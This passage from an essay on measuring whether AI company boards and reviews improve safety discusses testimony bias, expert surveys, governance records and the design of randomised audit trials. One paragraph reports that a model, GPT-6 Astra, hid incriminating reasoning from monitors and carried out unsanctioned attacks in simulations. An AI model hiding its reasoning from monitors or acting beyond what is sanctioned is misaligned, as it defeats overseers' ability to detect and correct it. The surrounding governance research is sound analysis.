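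The main bias in testimony from departing staff is selection. People who dislike a company's direction are more likely to leave, and satisfied colleagues have little reason to testify against their employer. If 5% of a company's 4,000 employees think the board ignores safety, that is 200 people, and a lawyer needs only a few of them to testify. Hindsight can also make a vague worry seem like a clear warning. In a trial, the lawyers choose the witnesses and the questions. The man who brought this case also owns a competitor.

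Some testimony deserves more weight because it goes against the interests of the witness or the side that called them. Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI when he criticised its chief executive. Campbell, a witness for Musk, conceded to OpenAI's lawyers that in her "speculative opinion" the company's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Claims that others can check are also more useful than general impressions. For example, anyone can compare the CVs of the old and new directors or check when a team was closed.

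Even accurate testimony about the teams OpenAI closed may not be evidence about the board. OpenAI might have closed them under any directors, for instance because it had moved their work elsewhere. To attribute the closures to the change of directors, a researcher would have to show that the old board would have prevented them, or at least that it had resisted similar plans.

In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. These employees work with models that outsiders can't test, so their fears are worth taking seriously. But worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, which biases the report, and "many" could mean 30 people or 3,000. An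 anonymous survey of all safety staff, repeated every few months by an outside body, would at least show what share of them are worried.

The Axios report is even less informative about governance. Both companies were still holding the models back, which could be because of their boards, managers or staff. Fear among employees could mean that oversight is failing, or that a company is honest enough to tell its employees bad news.

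Expert surveys avoid the problem of disgruntled staff but have their own biases. The best-known, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett et al., 2023), asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what developers of advanced AI should do. The 51 who replied agreed, on average, with every statement, and 98% of them supported practices such as assessing risks before a release and letting outsiders audit models.

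The survey was useful in 2023, when few such norms existed, and it shows that these practices were not a fringe demand. But agreement that companies should adopt a practice is not evidence that the practice works. American politicians also agreed that banks needed risk committees, and the studies of the Dodd-Frank Act found no sign that requiring them reduced risk. The survey is biased by who was asked and who answered, since people who work on AI governance tend to believe in it. Because all 50 statements drew agreement, the survey also does little to distinguish effective practices from merely respectable ones.

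### The records that would settle most

Companies already hold most of the evidence that would answer these questions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, the leaders' decision and the committee's review should each produce documents. If a safeguard is missing from the documents on the recommendation and the decision, and appears only after the committee meets, the committee is its most likely source.

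Four kinds of record would be especially valuable:

| Record | What it could settle | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes and briefing papers | Whether the committee or trust knew about a problem in time, and what it asked | Lawyers may keep minutes bland, and the real discussion may happen elsewhere |
| Release decisions with dates, including earlier planned dates | Whether managers changed their plans before or after the review | Managers may propose an early date that they expect to miss |
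| Dissenting votes and written objections | Whether members disagreed with managers, and who prevailed | A unanimous vote may follow a private bargain |
| Risk assessments before and after review | Whether the review changed the safeguards or only the wording | Managers may show the committee a draft that they have already softened |

The release of GPT-6 Astra shows why the last row matters. OpenAI announced on 3 September that the model was better aligned than its predecessor but also better at hiding incriminating reasoning from monitors. According to Jackson, UK AISI reported later that month that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The assessments the committee received would show whether it knew about either problem and whether it asked for anything before the release.

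Drafts change for many reasons, so a later version with more safeguards doesn't prove that the committee's review helped. A researcher could compare the safeguards that the committee questioned with those it didn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that managers strengthened 12 of the 20 safeguards the committee questioned (60%) and 10 of the 50 it didn't (20%). That difference would suggest that the questions mattered. But the committee may have questioned the weakest safeguards, which managers would have fixed anyway, so it would help to know what managers had planned before the meeting.

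The choice of cases matters as much as access to the files. A company that opens its records for one release will probably pick one in which its committee looks good. Researchers should ask for the records on every major model from a fixed period, including models the company never released. They could agree to keep technical details secret and publish only the sequence of decisions. The obvious places to start would be GPT-6.1 Astra and the two models whose delay the committee requested at OpenAI, and the successive drafts of the February 2026 policy, with the trustees' comments, at Anthropic.

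## Randomised audits and experiments on boards

A company's internal records can show why it delayed one model, but not how much a review body changes releases on average. The most reliable way to measure that average effect is to choose at random which cases get the review. Atanasov and Black found no such randomised trial of corporate governance, but researchers have run experiments on related questions with safety inspectors, pollution auditors and boards set up in the laboratory. AI companies could copy parts of these experiments without choosing their directors at random.

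### What a lottery solves

A lottery removes selection bias because its outcome does not depend on how cautious, rich or capable anyone is. On average, it makes the two groups alike in these respects and in ones nobody has thought to measure, which no regression can adjust for.

However, the groups have to be large. Suppose a regulator randomly chose three of six AI companies to get a new board committee. There are 20 ways to choose the three, and swapping the two groups gives a difference of the same size in the opposite direction, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Trials need to randomise something more numerous than companies, such as workplaces, audits or releases.

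Assigning reviews by lottery doesn't correct a poor outcome measure. If reviewed teams learn to pass a test without making their products safer, the reviews will appear to improve safety. A lottery also doesn't prevent interference between teams, since a reviewed team may pass on what it learns to an unreviewed one.

People may also behave differently because they know they are being watched, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Some of this is a real benefit, because a review is supposed to make people more careful. But the results are misleading if people are responding to the study itself, since the extra care may fade once the researchers leave. If the control group feels watched too, the trial will understate the review's effect.

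### Do inspections prevent injuries?

California's workplace safety regulator used to pick some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected companies had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs, as Levine (2012) told Congress. The study found no effect on jobs or wages, and no fall in sales or credit ratings.

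Random selection rules out the possibility that injuries fell only because inspectors visited workplaces after an unusually bad year, when injuries were likely to fall anyway. An inspection may also lead an employer to record injuries more fully, in which case the true benefit was larger than the measured one.

The study supports one part of the case for AI governance, that outside inspection can reduce harm, though it doesn't concern boards. The inspectors worked for an agency that can fine employers, so the result may not apply to an evaluator who can only write a report. They also knew what a dangerous workplace looks like, whereas AI evaluators are still working out how to test for the worst risks.

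### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire outside auditors, who measure their pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories often paid less for an audit than the measurements cost to take, which suggests that auditors were making up some of the figures.

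Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their study covered 473 factories, and a lottery put 233 of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Factories under the old rules reported paying about 24,000.
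- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the factory.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old rules. There, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59% did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so better incentives explain the change, rather than better auditors.

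Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The size of the effect depends partly on a few control factories with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

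This is strong evidence that a reviewer's independence matters, because both groups of factories already had to have outside audits. It can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together and had too few factories to test each separately. They doubt that every part would work alone. For example, a central fund would achieve little if factories could still choose a lenient auditor. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers didn't randomise when it started.

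In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House that resembles Gujarat's old system. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and aims to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. AI auditors may be far more honest than Gujarat's were, since some are non-profits with reputations to protect. But a company that hires its own auditor can replace it, and only repeat tests by someone else would show whether this affects the auditor's reports.

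### Who holds the votes

An honest report may still change nothing if insiders control the board that reads it. *Corporate Board Composition, Protocols, and Voting Behavior* (Gillette, Noe and Rebello, 2003) studied this in a laboratory, where participants voted as board members. Some were insiders, who had private information about which policy was best for the institution but could gain from a different one. Others were "watchdogs", who wanted the best policy but lacked this information.

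In theory, a board with a majority of watchdogs can still reach the best policy, and the experiments strongly supported this. The theory also requires insiders to face a penalty when board members disagree, but such penalties seemed to make little difference in the laboratory. In a later experiment with several board designs, Gillette, Noe and Rebello found that single-tier boards controlled by outsiders adopted the best policy most often. This mildly challenges Adams and Ferreira's case for separating the advisory body from the supervisory one.

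These experiments support the part of the claim about voting rules, such as the Anthropic trust's right to elect four of seven directors. They show that outsiders don't need to know as much as managers to be useful. However, the experimenters made sure that the outsiders were trustworthy, while at a real company people often disagree about whether they are. The insiders also couldn't threaten to leave and take the staff with them, as Altman could at OpenAI in 2023.

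### Three trials that AI companies could run

Few companies would let a lottery choose their directors, but they could randomise the reviews that directors order.

A company could choose some of its proposed releases at random for an extra independent review. Each team would submit its final plan before the selection, so researchers could see what the review changed. This design would not measure deterrence, because every team knows its release might be chosen and may take more care in advance. To measure deterrence as well, the company could tell some teams the chance of a review is 10% and others 50%, and compare the plans they submit.

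The second trial would adapt the Gujarat experiment. For half of its releases, the company would choose an outside evaluator from an approved list, and for the other half a lottery would pick one from the same list. Fees and access would be identical, which would isolate the effect of letting the company choose. A second evaluator would repeat the tests and count how often the first had missed or left out a serious problem. If the rate fell from 29% to 5%, as false reports did in Gujarat, fewer than 40 evaluations in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it fell only to 17%, the trial would need about 190 in each group.

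A company that has already decided to create a review body could instead phase it in. With 24 product teams, it might bring six randomly chosen teams under review every two months and use those still waiting as controls. But the last teams would join after six months, leaving no controls, so the trial could not detect any effect that takes a year to appear.

### How many releases a trial would need

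In the trial of extra reviews, the unit would be one proposed release, meaning a new product or a significant change to an existing one, such as letting an agent delete files. The outcome would be whether the release goes out with at least one serious problem unfixed. The extra reviewers shouldn't judge this, because they will find more problems in the releases they review. A separate team should run the same tests on every release in both groups, without knowing which ones had the extra review.

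If p₀ is the share of releases with a serious unfixed problem in the control group and p₁ is the share in the reviewed group, the number of releases needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra review cuts the share from 30% to 15%. Then

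n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1275) / 0.0225 ≈ 118

so the trial needs 236 releases in total. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumption | Control group | Reviewed group | Releases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review halves a common problem | 30% | 15% | 118 |
| Review cuts it by a third | 30% | 20% | About 290 |
| Review halves it, but control teams learn from reviewed ones | 22% | 15% | About 480 |
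| Review halves a rare problem | 2% | 1% | About 2,300 |

Companies release too few of their most capable models for this trial. If six companies each released five such models a year, collecting 236 releases would take almost eight years. The trial is therefore feasible only for products and updates, so a company would have to argue separately that reviews which catch an agent's excessive permissions would also catch a dangerous model.

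The third row of the table shows how much spillovers can weaken a trial. Suppose a team's March release gets the extra review, which reveals that the team's agents don't keep proper logs. The team will presumably fix the logs in its April release too, even if the lottery puts that release in the control group. As such lessons spread, the control group's rate falls from 30% to 22%. The trial then shows a benefit of 7 percentage points instead of 15, and needs four times as many releases to detect it.

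Randomising whole teams would keep each team's releases in the same group. But releases from one team resemble each other, so each adds less information, as with the correlated share prices in Norway. With 10 releases per team and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9. Each group would then need about 224 releases (23 teams), still fewer than the 480 in the third row.

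Reviewing some teams can still affect the others. Many products run on the same underlying model, so a fix to the model reaches reviewed and unreviewed teams alike, which makes the reviews look less effective than they are. The outcome should therefore count only problems in the product itself, such as flaws in its permissions or monitoring. The reviews can also look more effective than they are, for instance if managers take engineers from unreviewed teams to fix what the reviewers found.

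To measure spillovers, a company could review a quarter of the teams in some divisions and three-quarters in others, again choosing at random. If unreviewed teams do better where more of their colleagues had a review, lessons are spreading. If they do worse, the reviews are probably taking resources from them. Duflo and colleagues found tentative signs of a spillover in Gujarat, where auditors became more accurate at factories under the old rules soon after the colleges had checked their work.

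### Objections to drawing lots

If a company chose at random which releases got an extra safety review, some releases would miss a review that might have caught a dangerous flaw. Every release would still get the company's normal review, and the company could exclude its most dangerous models from the randomisation and always give them the extra review. The separate testers could also report any serious flaw as soon as they had recorded it, so that no control release kept a known flaw for the sake of the study.

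Reviewers rarely have time to examine everything, and a lottery is a fair way to choose what they examine. Levine, Toffel and Johnson ran a randomised trial of a federal inspection programme for workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. So regulators have accepted lotteries even where the danger was well above average. If the most dangerous models are exempt from the lottery, however, the trial would provide no direct evidence about them.

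One objection is that customers would be part of an experiment they hadn't agreed to. They haven't agreed to the present arrangements either, but that only partly answers the objection, so an independent ethics committee should approve the trial and be able to stop it early if one group does much worse.

Companies will also worry about delays. If an extra review takes a week, a company that runs the trial alone loses time to its rivals. Six companies could run it together with 40 releases each, which would provide a large enough sample and slow them all by about the same amount.

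Legal risk is harder to deal with, because a randomised trial produces written evidence that a company released products with serious problems. California is already suing OpenAI, so the company's lawyers would probably object. Anonymous results would help. After the first year in Gujarat, the regulator received only summaries of auditors' accuracy, which lacked the details it needed to punish particular factories. But a court could still demand an AI company's own records. A government that wanted such trials might have to limit its use of the results in lawsuits, which would be hard to defend if someone had been hurt.

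A company might also withhold an unwelcome result, so it should register in advance the outcomes it will measure and give an outside body the right to publish the results, whatever they are.

### Why these trials can't test ownership

All three trials test review procedures. None would show that Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation makes its company safer, because each company's owners and directors would be the same for both groups of releases.

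The trials would estimate the effect of a board's action on safety (β in Hermalin and Weisbach's notation), but not the effect of the company's structure on what the board does (φ). Suppose a review lowers the share of releases with a serious problem by 15 percentage points, but a trust raises the share of releases that the company reviews by only 2 percentage points. The trust's effect through reviews is then 0.02 × 15, or 0.3 percentage points.

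A finding that independent reviews don't make releases safer would be more informative about ownership than a finding that they do. It would mean that even a committed trust or foundation can't make a company safer by ordering more reviews, though it could still do so in other ways, such as by replacing the chief executive.

### Who could run the trials

Evaluators who already work inside a company, such as METR's team at Anthropic, are in the best position to collect the data. They might be able to record a product team's plans before a review and check afterwards what changed. But they need the company's permission, and one company may not have enough product teams for an experiment.

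Congress could make such access compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the draft SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations instead. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which would leave time to write a lottery into the rules. None of these bills has become law.

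The industry may move faster. OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). It is modelled on the body American brokers use to regulate themselves. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

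The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would accredit auditors, support outside testing before release and write rules for reporting incidents, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report. It would suit the trial of randomly assigned evaluators very well because it would have a list of approved evaluators to draw from, and it could collect fees from the companies and pay evaluators out of a central fund, as in Gujarat.

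But the companies being evaluated are designing the body, so it might repeat the conflict of interest that the trial is meant to study. The scientific advisers under discussion include Paul Christiano, a director of the OpenAI Foundation, and Beth Barnes, who runs METR, although the organisers had not yet approached everyone on their list. Both are well qualified, but Christiano helps oversee one of the companies and METR could be one of the evaluators in the lottery. A university or government agency should therefore draw the lots and analyse the results. Another limitation is that the first round of evaluations is not expected to include Meta.

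The White House accord provides an earlier opportunity. All six companies accepted the same deadlines, so researchers can't compare early adopters with late ones. But Stan notes that the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish. If they can't examine every product team at once, they could draw lots to decide which to audit first, and the teams still waiting would serve as controls.
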